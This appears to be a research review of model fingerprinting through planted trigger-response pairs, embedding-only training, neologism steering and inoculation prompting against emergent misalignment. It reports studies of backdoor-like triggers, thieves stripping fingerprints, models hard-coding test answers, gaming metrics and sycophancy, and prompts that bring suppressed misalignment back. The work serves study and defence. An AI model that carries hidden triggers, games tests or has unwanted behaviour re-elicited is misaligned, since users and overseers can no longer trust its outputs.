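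Merging a fingerprinted model with its clean original by averaging their weights partly restores the original embeddings. If the fingerprinted model's share of the average is α, an embedding that planting moved by d ends up αd from where it began. Nasery and colleagues merged a fully fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B containing 1,024 fingerprint pairs with its clean original. They found that 96.1% of the pairs still worked when the fingerprinted model's share was 90%, 74.1% when it was 50%, and 11.7% when it was 20%.

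### Freezing weights to keep triggers out

Someone who fine-tunes a model on untrusted data wants to keep the model from learning a hidden trigger. Lamparth and Reuel tested whether freezing some weights would help. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium on book passages, 3% of which contained the trigger phrase and a toxic sentence, and froze different parts of the model in each run.

Freezing the embeddings and the feed-forward networks of layers 2 and 3 lowered trigger success from 0.29 to 0.10 without worsening the model's fit to its validation text. Freezing a single feed-forward network worked nearly as well, even late in the model. Success was 0.14 when the frozen network was in layer 2 or layer 13, and 0.12 when it was in layer 16 or layer 22. These results therefore don't show that triggers form mainly in the embeddings and early layers. No reported run froze only the embeddings, so their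 contribution is unknown.

Two smaller experiments suggest that embeddings help. In three-layer toy models, Lamparth and Reuel got the strongest triggers by training only the embeddings and the first feed-forward network. They also built a trigger by hand in a clean GPT-2 Medium, replacing two feed-forward networks with simple matrices. Success was very low, at 0.03, and rose only to 0.06 when they also replaced 40% of the numbers in the trigger's embeddings with those from a swear word's embedding.

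### Where newer methods put the change

Cai and colleagues train all the weights, but on a single key-response pair made of rare tokens, with 11 to 15 in the key and five in the response. Planting took six minutes on LLaMA2 7B Chat. Random sequences as long as the key triggered the response 5.6% of the time, compared with 65.6% for a scrambled-key fingerprint in the same model. But the random sequences came from the whole vocabulary, so someone who knew that the key contained only rare tokens would make better guesses.

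LoRA-FP, the method in *Unlocking the Effectiveness of LoRA-FP for Seamless Transfer Implantation of Fingerprints*, trains a fingerprint into a LoRA adapter on a base model. A developer can then merge that adapter into any number of models descended from the base. The paper tests this mainly by moving an adapter from LLaMA2 7B to WizardMath 7B. After further training on 10,000 Alpaca examples, half of the transferred scrambled keys still worked, but none did when the adapter had been trained on WizardMath directly. Further training on 3,000 ShareGPT conversations erased the scrambled keys in both cases. According to the paper, full fine-tuning is more robust, but it takes more compute and harms the model more.

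FPEdit changes selected feed-forward weights. It relies on knowledge editing, a group of methods for changing a single fact in a model, such as the name of a country's president. In each feed-forward network, a matrix W turns an internal vector k into an output vector v. For a key with internal vector k\*, FPEdit first searches for an output v\* that makes the model give the planted response. It then calculates a change Δ such that

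(W + Δ)k\* ≈ v\*, while Δk ≈ 0 for vectors k from ordinary text.

It makes this change in layers 4 to 8 of the LLaMA models and Mistral. The second condition approximately preserves ordinary behaviour, while editing an unused embedding row in an untied model preserves it exactly. Planting ten pairs in LLaMA2 7B takes less than two minutes.

Wang and colleagues use short English keys, such as "MODEL OWNER" with the response "MICROSOFT". A thief who runs a model as an online service may reject strange prompts, for example by checking their perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. FPEdit's keys had an average perplexity of 43, within the normal range for user prompts, while scrambled keys averaged about 1,800 and rare-token keys about 6,800. However, an unrelated model may give the right response to a natural key by chance. For example, one of the ten pairs is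 "CORE ARCHITECTURE" and "TRANSFORMER", a sensible answer for almost any language model.

*PREE* (Yue, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also edits feed-forward weights, but plants at least 100 pairs. Each key is a question about a place, preceded by an invented scholarly source such as a rediscovered codex from Alexandria, and the response is always the made-up place name "Virendale". The model may therefore learn a general rule, to answer "Virendale" whenever such a source precedes a question about a place, instead of memorising each pair separately. In Llama 3 8B, at least 89% of the keys still worked after users trained the model further when 500 pairs had been planted, compared with 51% to 64% with 100 pairs.

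Nasery and colleagues return to full fine-tuning and plant up to 24,576 key-response pairs. Their keys are ordinary English sentences of about 16 tokens. To choose a response, they rank the possible next tokens by probability, skip the most likely ones, which together make up 80% of the probability, and pick at random from the next three. The response is unusual but still plausible, so the model has to change less to learn it. To protect ordinary performance, they move the weights back towards their original values at every step and mix in text that the original model generated.

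An owner can check all five fingerprints by sending prompts to the suspect model, without access to its weights.

| Method | Models | Pairs | Success before | Success after users' training | Ordinary performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | Four 7B chat models | 1 | 100% | 100% on LLaMA2 | Little change on two tests |
| LoRA-FP | WizardMath 7B | Probably 10 scrambled, 20 rare-token | 100% | 0–90% scrambled, 5–70% rare-token | Compared only with direct planting |
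| FPEdit | Four models, 6B to 8B | 10 | 100% | 98.3% after full fine-tuning, 99.6% after LoRA | Average drop below 0.05 on 20 tests |
| PREE | Llama 3 8B | 100 | 92% | 51–64% after LoRA | 57.3% before and after, on 19 tests |
| PREE | Qwen2.5 7B | 100 | 98% | 97–98% after LoRA | 62.8% before, 62.9% after |
| Nasery and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | About 99% | 77% with protection of ordinary performance, 97.1% without | Average score of 61.1 with protection, 58.0 without |

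(The numbers of pairs for LoRA-FP are an inference from its success rates, which come in steps of 10% for scrambled keys and 5% for rare tokens.)

The results from Nasery and colleagues show a direct trade-off. Protecting ordinary performance raised the benchmark score by 3.1 points, but 20 percentage points fewer pairs survived. They accept this because a large number of surviving pairs is strong evidence even when many others have failed. If an unrelated model matches each response with a probability of at most 1/k, the probability that it matches at least m out of M is no more than

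exp(−(2/M)(m − M/k)²).

They choose from three tokens, so k is 3. If 8 out of 10 pairs match, the probability of that happening by coincidence is at most about 1.3%. If 788 out of 1,024 match, or 77%, the limit is about 10⁻¹⁶⁹. With many pairs, an owner can also reveal some in a dispute and keep the others secret.

A user can still disrupt these fingerprints without training the model. When Nasery and colleagues put an unfamiliar system prompt in front of each key, the success rate with 1,024 pairs dropped from 99.2% to 55.1%. Planting the pairs with a variety of system prompts brought it back to 98.5%.

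### Why the results conflict

The figures in the table come from different tests. Yue and colleagues trained with LoRA until the loss stopped falling, while Nasery and colleagues made two passes over Alpaca. Wang and colleagues sampled each response ten times, which is a harder test than always taking the most probable token.

Results for the older methods used for comparison vary even more. With Llama 3 8B, the scrambled-key fingerprint's survival rate after users' LoRA training was 100% in the FPEdit paper and 0% in the PREE paper. Wang and colleagues (FPEdit) had planted it in the chat version by full fine-tuning, whereas Yue and colleagues (PREE) had used LoRA on the base version, which they say may partly explain their low figure. PREE's large advantage over the older fingerprint is therefore weak evidence of how it compares with the best version of that fingerprint.

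The rare-token results differ for similar reasons. Cai and colleagues trained on one pair for 30 passes and saw little harm on two benchmarks. Wang and colleagues trained on ten pairs for two or three passes and found a substantial loss over 20 tests. Their comparison may also contain a copying error. For Mistral after full fine-tuning, they list the same success rates for the scrambled-key fingerprint as for ordinary fine-tuning on their own English keys. One of these rates is 66.3%, which fits 53 successes in 80 attempts but is impossible with the 100 attempts that ten English keys would give. Such an error would not affect FPEdit's own results.

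Li and colleagues avoided some of these problems by testing ten ways of planting a fingerprint with the same keys, models and later training. They used ten scrambled keys with a shared response. On Llama 3.2 3B, LoRA and three editing methods (AlphaEdit, RLEdit and UltraEdit) all had a 100% success rate before the later training. After 2,500 steps of training on Alpaca, in the harsher of two settings, the rate fell to 0% for LoRA and AlphaEdit and to 80% for RLEdit, but stayed at 100% for UltraEdit.

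AlphaEdit's complete failure here is surprising, because both FPEdit and PREE build on it. The keys may be one reason. When Wang and colleagues gave FPEdit scrambled keys, only about 7% worked even before users' training, compared with 100% of the English keys. But Li and colleagues planted scrambled keys with AlphaEdit without difficulty. The two studies used different models, and FPEdit calculates k\* from the key alone, while the usual method averages over several contexts. Neither paper tests which difference matters.

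UltraEdit had a perfect score, but the model it fingerprinted gave the response to all ten lookalike keys as well as the ten real ones, so it had probably learned to respond to scrambled text in general. Such a broad rule may survive training on ordinary text more easily than ten specific associations, but it identifies the owner less precisely. The model fingerprinted with AlphaEdit responded to seven of the ten lookalikes.

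UltraEdit and AlphaEdit both locate weights associated with a fact and then edit them, but one method's edits survived later training and the other's vanished. This suggests that persistence doesn't depend only on which part of the model a method changes. The choice of keys and how firmly the model learns them seem to matter at least as much.

None of these comparisons retests embedding-only training, though Yue and colleagues mention it as an option. A fair test would train only the rows of rare tokens, score only the response, and then apply the same user fine-tuning as in the FPEdit tests. It should also include a thief who restores those rows to their original values, since behaviour that survives ordinary fine-tuning would offer little protection if a thief could remove it in seconds.

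Training only the embeddings may not work for some newer triggers. In *CTCC* (2025), the trigger is a contradiction between two messages in a conversation. A user might say that they dislike drinking water, then mention drinking three bottles that day. None of these words is suspicious by itself, and the same words in a consistent conversation should not trigger the response. Trained embeddings could help only if the frozen layers already detect the contradiction. *CTCC* instead uses LoRA to train the layers on about 2,000 examples, including consistent conversations with normal responses.

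## Which behaviours can a few trained embeddings produce?

One trained embedding can make a frozen model answer in a single sentence, flatter the user or get the facts wrong. In most experiments so far, an instruction in English would have produced much the same behaviour. A few experiments trained vectors for tasks the model had previously done badly, but those tasks all followed a rule.

### How neologism learning works

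A neologism is a newly coined word. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim proposed neologism learning in early 2025, and Hewitt and colleagues tested it more fully later that year. A developer adds a new word and trains only its embedding, using examples of a behaviour. Each example has a prompt, such as "How do I get promoted? Give me a ⟨new word⟩ answer", a chosen response that shows the behaviour, and a rejected response that doesn't. The prompt doesn't explain the word. Because the model's layers are frozen, training can reduce the loss only by finding an embedding that makes responses like the chosen ones more likely.

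The loss compares the model during training with the original. For a response y to a prompt x, let

r(y) = log p(y | x) − log p₀(y | x),

where p is the probability under the current vector and p₀ the probability under the starting vector. The loss is then

−log σ(β · [r(chosen) − r(rejected)]) − log σ(β · r(chosen)).

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim set to 0.2. (Both papers print a plus sign before the original model's part of the first term, apparently by mistake.)

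The first term alone is a common loss called direct preference optimisation. It falls whenever the chosen response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) points out that this can happen while the chosen response itself becomes less likely. In the first neologism experiments, both responses became less likely and the model's text degenerated. The second term prevents this by rewarding an increase in the chosen response's own probability.

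Suppose training raises the log-probability of the chosen response by 10 and lowers that of the rejected one by 5. With β = 0.2, the first term is 0.05 and the second is 0.13. If training instead lowers both log-probabilities, the chosen one by 10 and the rejected one by 25, the first term stays at 0.05 because the difference is still 15, but the second rises to 2.13.

Hewitt and colleagues also noticed that the trained vectors could become unusually long, and worried about how a word with such a long vector would behave in other contexts. In some runs they added a penalty of 0.1 × max(‖e‖ − 1, 0), where ‖e‖ is the vector's length, which penalises only the length above 1.

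### Seven behaviours in a small model

The main experiment used Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google chat model. For each behaviour, a stronger model answered 700 varied questions three times with an added instruction, such as "Be as concise as possible". This gave 2,100 training examples per behaviour. The new word's vector started as a copy of the one for "accurate" or "single". Hewitt and colleagues then tested each word on 100 other questions. They used another model to score flattery, refusals and wrong answers from 1 to 10.

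| Behaviour | Measure | Without the word | Training data | With the word | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | Words | 778 | 1,512 | 1,046 | 36% |
| Short answers | Words | 787 | 90 | 54 | 105% |
| Single sentence | Sentences | 42.9 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 98% |
| Frequent use of "like" | Share of words | 0.3% | 9.0% | 9.3% | 103% |
| Flattery | Score | 1.6 | 8.5 | 8.7 | 103% |
| Refusal | Score | 1.3 | 9.1 | 8.7 | 95% |
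| Wrong answers | Score | 1.3 | 7.6 | 7.8 | 103% |

In the last column, 100% means the word moved the model as far from its normal behaviour as the training data were. The average was 92%, or 101% without the long answers.

The poor result for long answers probably reflects the model's limits more than the vector's. When Hewitt and colleagues gave Gemma a detailed English instruction to be exhaustive and digressive, it closed only 39% of the gap. The training answers came from a stronger model, which may have been better at writing 1,500 words on one question.

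A trained word can sometimes achieve more than a plain request. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim asked an older model, Gemma 2B, for answers of 600 to 1,000 words, and its answers were always too short. When they replaced "Ensure" in the request with a trained word, many answers reached the required length. They also trained a word to make answers more varied and tested it in a game of guessing a number from 1 to 9. Gemma normally guessed 5 or 7 so often that it had only about a 20% chance of finding the right number in 100 tries. The new word raised this chance sharply.

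The choice of loss mattered for some behaviours. Training only on the likelihood of the chosen responses closed 70% of the gap on average. It did almost as well as the preference loss for short answers, but closed only 30% of the gap for "like" and 65% for flattery.

Hewitt and colleagues also tried to teach Gemma five of the words by putting ten examples in the prompt instead of training. This closed 46% of the gap, compared with 101% for the trained words. The larger Gemini 2.5 Flash closed 96% from examples alone, so a trained vector may be less necessary in a stronger model.

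They then trained words for five concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for controlling what models write about. The concepts included references to islands and forms of the word "write". A judge model gave each response up to 2 points. The trained words scored between 1.54 and 1.91, English descriptions of the concepts between 1.72 and 1.92, and prompts with neither between 0 and 0.4. In this test, the chosen responses came from Gemma prompted with the English descriptions, so the trained words only had to reproduce the effect of instructions the model could already follow.

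A token trained on examples of a trait may not produce that trait by itself. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, which uses trained tokens to label unwanted behaviour, the token made reckless answers only slightly more likely on a frozen Qwen model and no more likely on Gemma.

### What the model writes about its new words

Hewitt and colleagues prompted Gemma to define its new words, although no training example had described them. For the wrong-answer word, the model generated "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". Because such a description could sound right but be made up, they replaced the word in the prompt with the description and measured whether the behaviour still appeared.

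Gemma answered 12 questions about each word, and Gemini condensed the answers into one instruction per word. These instructions closed 83% of the gap on average, nearly as much as the words themselves. Single synonyms did much worse. The synonym Gemma gave most often closed 25% of the gap, and the best one closed 39%.

One synonym for the single-sentence word was "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call this a machine-only synonym, meaning a word that has a similar effect on models but that people see as unrelated.

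Many of the other synonyms seem to come from the vector's starting point. The word for frequent use of "like" began as a copy of "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone", none of which made the model use "like" much more often. The word for short answers began as a copy of "accurate", and its synonyms included "accurate", "exact" and "precise". Training can evidently give a vector a strong new effect without removing its old meaning.

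The replacement test also has a weakness, because it compares only a score, and a different behaviour can score well too. For wrong answers, the condensed instruction closed 127% of the gap, more than the trained word did. But it told the model to reply with random words or strings of characters, which are wrong answers but not the kind in the training data, which came from a request for incorrect or badly flawed answers. The questions also contained the request for a "⟨new word⟩ answer", so the replies mixed descriptions of the behaviour with the behaviour. For example, Gemma's replies about the "like" word were full of "like", and Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini copied this from them.

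### One vector against LoRA

*Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) compares a trained word with LoRA on Mistral 7B Instruct. The word has 4,096 trainable numbers and the LoRA adapter has 3,407,872, or 832 times as many. The two behaviours were answering in under 50 words and writing for schoolchildren, and a judge model scored the second from 1 to 10. Both methods used the same 1,030 training questions, loss and settings, and were tested on 300 other questions.

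| Method | Mean length in words | Gap closed | Child-friendliness | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 303.1 | 0% | 3.0 | 0% |
| English instruction | 54.7 | 94.8% | 6.9 | 85.7% |
| Trained word | 53.0 | 95.5% | 6.1 | 69.2% |
| LoRA | 346.3 | −16.5% | 5.7 | 60.3% |
| Both trained words | 81.7 | 84.5% | 4.1 | 23.4% |

LoRA's negative figure comes mainly from answers in which the model repeated itself until it reached the 2,000-token limit. The median LoRA answer had 75.5 words, which closes 86.9% of the gap. Park and colleagues warn that they did not look for the best LoRA settings, and a model that repeats itself so often was probably badly trained. The settings may not have suited the single vector either. Park and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0001, while Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim used 0.02 for most of their words, though with a different optimiser.

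The experiment is good evidence that one vector is enough to produce these two behaviours, though it only weakly supports the claim that one vector is better than LoRA. Training the vector also took about 38% less time per pass over the data than LoRA. The time saving is far smaller than the reduction in trainable parameters because backpropagation still runs through the whole frozen model.

The English instruction is a stronger baseline. Without any training, it matched the trained word on short answers and beat it on child-friendly ones. The trained word is shorter to type, but here it did little that a careful prompt could not.

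### Using several words at once

When Park and colleagues used both trained words to ask for a short, child-friendly answer, child-friendliness almost disappeared. The answers also received the lowest scores for accuracy and relevance. The two words had been trained separately, never together in one prompt. Park and colleagues don't report results for an English request for both behaviours, but short answers for children don't seem inherently difficult.

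More varied training makes the new words easier to combine. Hewitt and colleagues first trained each word with a single form of request, and prompts containing two such words closed 52% of the gap on average. This rose to 76% when they trained with 16 forms of request, including some for an answer that was *not* of the new kind, and generally for ten times as many steps. Adding the penalty on vector length improved the result for prompts with one word from 96% to 105%, but reduced the result for two words to 54%, so keeping vectors short doesn't necessarily make them easier to combine.

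The words can also be trained together, as Hewitt and colleagues did for short answers, answers with many numbers, and answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than to a reference answer. The last property is hard to explain in English. The trained word produced it in 67% of cases, compared with 28% for five examples in the prompt. For short answers, the examples did better, succeeding in 92% of cases compared with 74% for the trained word.

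Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, instead trained a separate token that means "and". They first trained one token for each of 15 behaviours, such as answering in Spanish, in capitals or in 50 to 70 words. They then froze these tokens and trained the "and" token on pairs drawn from 11 of the behaviours. It also worked with the four left out of its training, and with three behaviours at once. Radevski and colleagues found that the tokens handled combinations better than English instructions did, and that using tokens and instructions together worked better still.

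In their training method, the frozen model first processes a question with an English instruction. Training then adjusts the new token's vector until the model gives similar probabilities when the token replaces the instruction. The vector is therefore always trained to reproduce behaviour the model already shows when given the instruction.

### Shifting every embedding by the same amount

A new word affects only prompts that contain it. Tavares, Semedo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can be Efficiently Steered via Minimal Embedding Layer Transformations*, train one vector b and add it to the embedding of every input token:

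T(e) = e + b.

The method, called TinyTE, gives up the guarantee that responses to other prompts stay the same, but the user doesn't need a special word. In a model with a separate output head, it is equivalent to training only the embeddings and requiring every row to move by the same amount.

The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on summarising news articles and translating between Czech and English. ROUGE-L and BLEU both measure overlap with a reference text, and higher scores are better.

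| Method | Trained numbers | Summaries (ROUGE-L) | Translation (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 22.47 | 19.66 |
| One soft-prompt vector | 4,096 | 33.81 | 29.20 |
| TinyTE | 4,096 | 36.23 | 27.30 |
| Whole embedding table | 525 million | 37.13 | 24.78 |
| LoRA | 23 million | 39.03 | 27.70 |

Training the whole table gave worse translations than TinyTE, even though it could have reached the same solution by adding b to every row. The same happened with Gemma 2, but not with Qwen 2.5. As with the F-Adapter, training may find a better solution when tokens share a change than when each row changes independently.

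Much of the improvement may come from learning the expected format, which a model can do without learning any Czech. Gemma 2's translations originally needed more than seven edits per reference word, which suggests that the model kept writing long after it had finished translating. TinyTE reduced this to 0.6.

Tavares and colleagues also applied TinyTE to the base version of Llama 2 7B, which had no training in following instructions. Training about 4,100 numbers made it follow instructions roughly as well as LoRA did with 20 million, though the full chat version was clearly better. They conclude that much of the ability was latent in the base model. Their method does considerably worse on inputs unlike its training data, and very small models don't benefit from it.

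### Skills the model did not have before

In *Skill Neologisms*, Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026) ask whether trained tokens can add a skill to a model. They first show that some ordinary words already do this. XOR compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ. When the prompt contained three worked examples, adding the word "XOR" improved accuracy more than adding a description of the operation. The word for the opposite operation, "XNOR", is about 15 times rarer in books and did not help.

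For their main experiment, Berthon and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model with half a billion weights to apply seven operations to strings of digits. For example, ADD adds 1 to each digit, so 472 becomes 583, and POL replaces odd digits with 1 and even ones with 0, so 472 becomes 010. They then froze the model and trained 20 vectors for each of two new operations. SHIFT moves every digit one place to the right and the last digit to the front, so 472 becomes 247. INV-POL swaps POL's 1s and 0s, so 472 becomes 101.

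The training data paired each new operation with all but one of the old ones, and the test used the pair left out. Average accuracy on these unfamiliar pairs was 85% for INV-POL and 72% for SHIFT. LoRA, which trained about 2.9 million weights compared with 17,920 for the embeddings, was just as good on familiar pairs but worst on unfamiliar ones. Training few weights seems to have helped. Five vectors were enough for nearly perfect results on familiar pairs, but accuracy on unfamiliar pairs fell once there were more than 20.

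INV-POL is equivalent to two steps the model already knew, adding 1 to each digit (with 9 wrapping round to 0) and then applying POL. For example, 472 becomes 583, then 101. The vectors may therefore only have had to trigger these steps in order. SHIFT has no such obvious shortcut, so it is better evidence that vectors can supply a rule the model lacks, although the original Qwen model may have seen similar tasks in training. Berthon and colleagues note that a new task has to be reasonably close to what the model learned in pretraining.

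They also trained tokens for two forms of argument, modus ponens and statistical syllogism, in a Llama model with 3 billion weights, using 300 examples for each form. When a prompt contained both sets of tokens, the model usually used both forms in its text, although they had trained each set separately. The prompts also defined each form and gave an example, so the tokens improved a skill that the prompt had already explained.

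### From behaviours to stored facts

These successes are not evidence that a few vectors could teach a model new facts or arbitrary pairs. A word for wrong answers doesn't contain a list of them, and SHIFT applies one rule to every string of digits.

A single vector can hold a lot of specific text. Sastre and Rosá describe "memory tokens", each trained to make a frozen model reproduce one passage. Berthon and colleagues cite work by Kuratov and colleagues that recovered 1,568 tokens from one vector. Fingerprinting a model with one new token as the key and a short secret as the response would be a much easier task of this kind.

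Several passages are harder to store than one because the same vector has to lead to different continuations. In Sastre and Rosá's example, two definitions both begin with the new token, so the model should generate two different texts from the same input. A developer could test how many random pairs one new token can store by training its embedding on a growing list and recording when accuracy starts to fall.

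## Can a trained word keep unwanted behaviour out of reach?

A trained word can make unwanted behaviour much harder to bring back with typed prompts if the developer removes the word's embedding before deploying the model. In the main tests so far, this worked well for reckless advice but failed for sycophancy and harassment. The behaviour also stays in the model, so anyone who can put the embedding back can restore it.

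### Inoculation prompting

A model often learns a useful skill and a bad habit from the same fine-tuning data. For example, a set of solutions to programming problems may include many that hard-code the answer to the visible test. Inoculation prompting keeps these examples but adds an instruction to produce the flaw. The developer removes the instruction after training, and the model then shows the flaw less often than if it had been trained on the same examples without the instruction.

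In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on solutions that all hard-coded the visible test. In some runs, they added an instruction, for example to write code that works only on that test. When later prompted without the instruction, these models cheated less and solved more problems than a model trained without one. With two of the four instructions, they also outperformed the original model, probably because the flawed solutions still taught correct Python syntax.

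Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on Spanish maths answers written in capitals. When the training prompt was "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt works by making the flawed answer less surprising. If the model gives the next training token a probability of p, the gradient of the loss with respect to that token's score is p − 1. A flawed token with a probability of 0.01 has a gradient of −0.99. If the prompt raises the probability to 0.9, the gradient shrinks to −0.1, and training puts much less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour.

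This explanation implies that the prompt has to mean something to the model, and Tan and colleagues found that a meaningless string did not work. But a model can learn the meaning beforehand. After they taught a small Qwen model to answer in Spanish when the prompt was "You are Bob", that prompt worked about as well for inoculation as plainly asking for Spanish. A similar association between "Alice" and answering in capitals worked less well.

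### Users can type the prompt too

Much of the later work concerns emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) used an inoculation prompt while training Qwen2.5 7B on five sets of harmful advice. The trained models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without a system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the inoculation prompt.

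Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that prompts similar in form to the inoculation prompt could also bring misalignment back, even if they were harmless or meant the opposite. Training GPT-4.1 on its own answers instead of another model's helped, but with the exact inoculation prompt it still gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, down from 21.6%.

Kwon and colleagues found that, across prompts, misalignment in the 7B model correlated more strongly with how closely the model's internal state matched its average state in training (rank correlation 0.89) than with how closely the prompt's text matched the inoculation prompt (0.67). They did not test whether this relationship is causal. If it is, a label would be safer if it put the model in a state that no ordinary text can produce.

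Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, kept the English label but contrasted it with ordinary prompts. They repeated a small set of clean examples, 5% of the data, until it filled a quarter of the training run. These examples appeared under varied ordinary prompts, while all the others appeared under the inoculation prompt. This method, called stratified inoculation prompting, reduced the unwanted behaviour under ordinary prompts in all six of their setups. The model still showed the behaviour when prompted for it.

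### Replacing the prompt with a trained word

Africa and Holmes's *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* replaces the English label with a new token, written here as ⟨z⟩. The method has three steps, and only the first trains the embedding alone.

The developer first adds an input row and an output row for ⟨z⟩, both copied from the word "thing", and trains only these rows, about 10,000 numbers in total, while every other weight stays frozen. In a model with tied embeddings, such as Gemma 4, the two rows are the same. The training data come from about 1,000 pairs of answers, one with the unwanted trait and one without. Most examples are questions about the word, such as whether an answer contains ⟨z⟩ or which of two answers contains more of it. In a pilot, training only on requests for "a ⟨z⟩ answer", as Hewitt and colleagues had done, failed to teach the word's meaning in 11 of 12 tests.

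In the second step, the developer freezes the new rows and trains a LoRA on the attention and feed-forward weights, using 5,000 examples. Half of them show the unwanted trait and have ⟨z⟩ as their entire system prompt. The other half repeat 500 clean examples under ordinary prompts, as in the stratified method.

The developer then deploys the model with the LoRA but without the rows for ⟨z⟩. The tokenizer splits anything a user types into ordinary tokens, so no text can produce the token ⟨z⟩. The embedding table is also identical to the original again, so the word can't be detected by comparing the two tables, as a fingerprint planted there would be.

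### Results on harmful advice

Africa and Holmes tested the method on Qwen3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and OLMo 3.1 32B. The main tasks were giving reckless advice on extreme sports, finance and medicine, and expressing unpopular tastes in art. Every training answer also included some historical background, which served as the wanted behaviour. An AI judge scored the results.

The most important test was whether users could trigger misalignment by typing the English label or a close variant. After stratified inoculation, 12% to 32% of answers to eight unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with at most 8% with the trained word. These figures exclude five of the 12 combinations of model and task, where either the original model already followed the label or no model became noticeably misaligned. For example, the original Qwen gave misaligned answers 19.2% of the time when asked to express unpopular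 tastes, more than any version fine-tuned on that task.

For extreme sports, Africa and Holmes also tested two other ways to keep users from typing the label. In the password method, also from Dymkiewicz and colleagues, the English label works only with a secret password, which the developer blocks at deployment. The second method, from *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026), replaces the prompt with a frozen LoRA adapter. Each cell in the table lists results for Qwen, Gemma and OLMo, in that order. Danger scores range from 0 to 1.

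| Method | Misaligned when a user types the label | Danger without the label | Answers with historical background |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inoculation | 54.2 / 38.7 / 1.7% | 0.89 / 0.77 / 0.43 | 89.7 / 94.5 / 49.5% |
| English label | 43.9 / 28.7 / 13.9% | 0.29 / 0.19 / 0.42 | 19.3 / 14.3 / 25.8% |
| Inoculation adapter | 8.4 / 44.3 / 1.0% | 0.32 / 0.22 / 0.32 | 2.5 / 6.0 / 1.3% |
| Stratified English label | 32.1 / 19.5 / 12.2% | 0.14 / 0.12 / 0.24 | 96.2 / 77.0 / 48.5% |
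| Stratified label with password | 4.0 / 4.6 / 2.8% | 0.13 / 0.12 / 0.24 | 97.0 / 65.5 / 44.0% |
| Trained word | 0.1 / 5.6 / 1.0% | 0.12 / 0.12 / 0.22 | 98.5 / 89.2 / 48.8% |

Without the label, the trained word was only slightly safer than the stratified English label. Its main benefit was that typing the label no longer had much effect. The password did almost as well on this test, but variants of it brought back much of the reckless advice, raising danger 0.30 to 0.55 above the original model's level.

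The trained word sometimes suppressed the wanted behaviour as well. OLMo included historical background in 26.5% of its finance answers and 14.8% of its medical answers, compared with 47.2% and 54.7% after stratified inoculation. OLMo kept the behaviour when it trained on the same data with an English label, so the clean examples did not cause the drop. Training seems to have encoded some of the wanted behaviour in the word itself. On OLMo, ⟨z⟩ made tokens such as "originated" and "Began" more likely, and these often open a historical account. Doubling the number of distinct clean examples raised the finance figure only to 29.7%.

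### Where the method fails

The trained word also worked on a dataset that teaches models to game a stated metric. On Qwen, misalignment under the typed label was 1.6% with the trained word, compared with 14.7% after stratified inoculation. Results for hard-coded test answers were mixed. With the trained word, typing the label made Qwen hard-code 29.7% of its solutions, compared with 75.6% after stratified inoculation, and OLMo 10.4%, compared with 80.9%. Gemma still hard-coded 73.7% of its solutions with the trained word, but the original Gemma did so almost every time someone asked, even without fine-tuning.

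In the sycophancy task, the training data showed the model praising users' correct answers to problems about common divisors, and the test measured how often it then accepted wrong ones. After training with the word, Qwen accepted 27.4% of wrong answers when tested without any label, slightly less than the 29.8% without inoculation but well above the 17.7% with the stratified label. OLMo accepted 18.1%, more than without inoculation. Africa and Holmes left out Gemma because the data did not make it sycophantic. Training had given the word its intended meaning, with 90% accuracy on held-out questions. But the LoRA made the models more agreeable in general, and removing the word did not undo that.

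For harassment, the models were trained on rude replies from a Reddit debating forum. After training with the word, typing the English label produced harassment scores of 41 to 54 out of 100, roughly twice as high as after stratified inoculation. The label is a request for a mean reply, which the original Qwen and OLMo also wrote readily. The word also captured less of the behaviour here. Each of its training pairs contained a rude Reddit reply and a polite version written by an AI model, so the two differed in style as well as rudeness.

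### What training the word adds

Two control tokens went through the same LoRA training and removal without word training. One kept its copy of the embedding row for "thing", and the other had a random row of typical length. The copied token prevented misalignment under the typed English label almost as well as the trained word. Across the sports and finance tests, misalignment under that label averaged 2.0% with the copied token and 1.8% with the trained word. The main result therefore comes mostly from no longer using English as the label, and does not show that word training matters.

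With the trained word, typing the ordinary word "thing" or a single letter did not noticeably raise the danger of Qwen's sports advice above the original model's. With the copied token, typing "thing" raised it by 0.47, almost as much as the token itself did (0.52). With the random row, typing the single letter raised it by 0.27. In the two untrained cases, Qwen seems to have learned to give reckless advice whenever the system prompt was one token long.

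Word training also reduced how often the behaviour appeared without any label, especially for hard-coded answers:

| Model | Copied row | Random row | Trained word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 16.7% | 17.7% | 4.4% |
| Gemma | 35.0% | 22.1% | 5.4% |
| OLMo | 65.6% | 63.4% | 5.6% |

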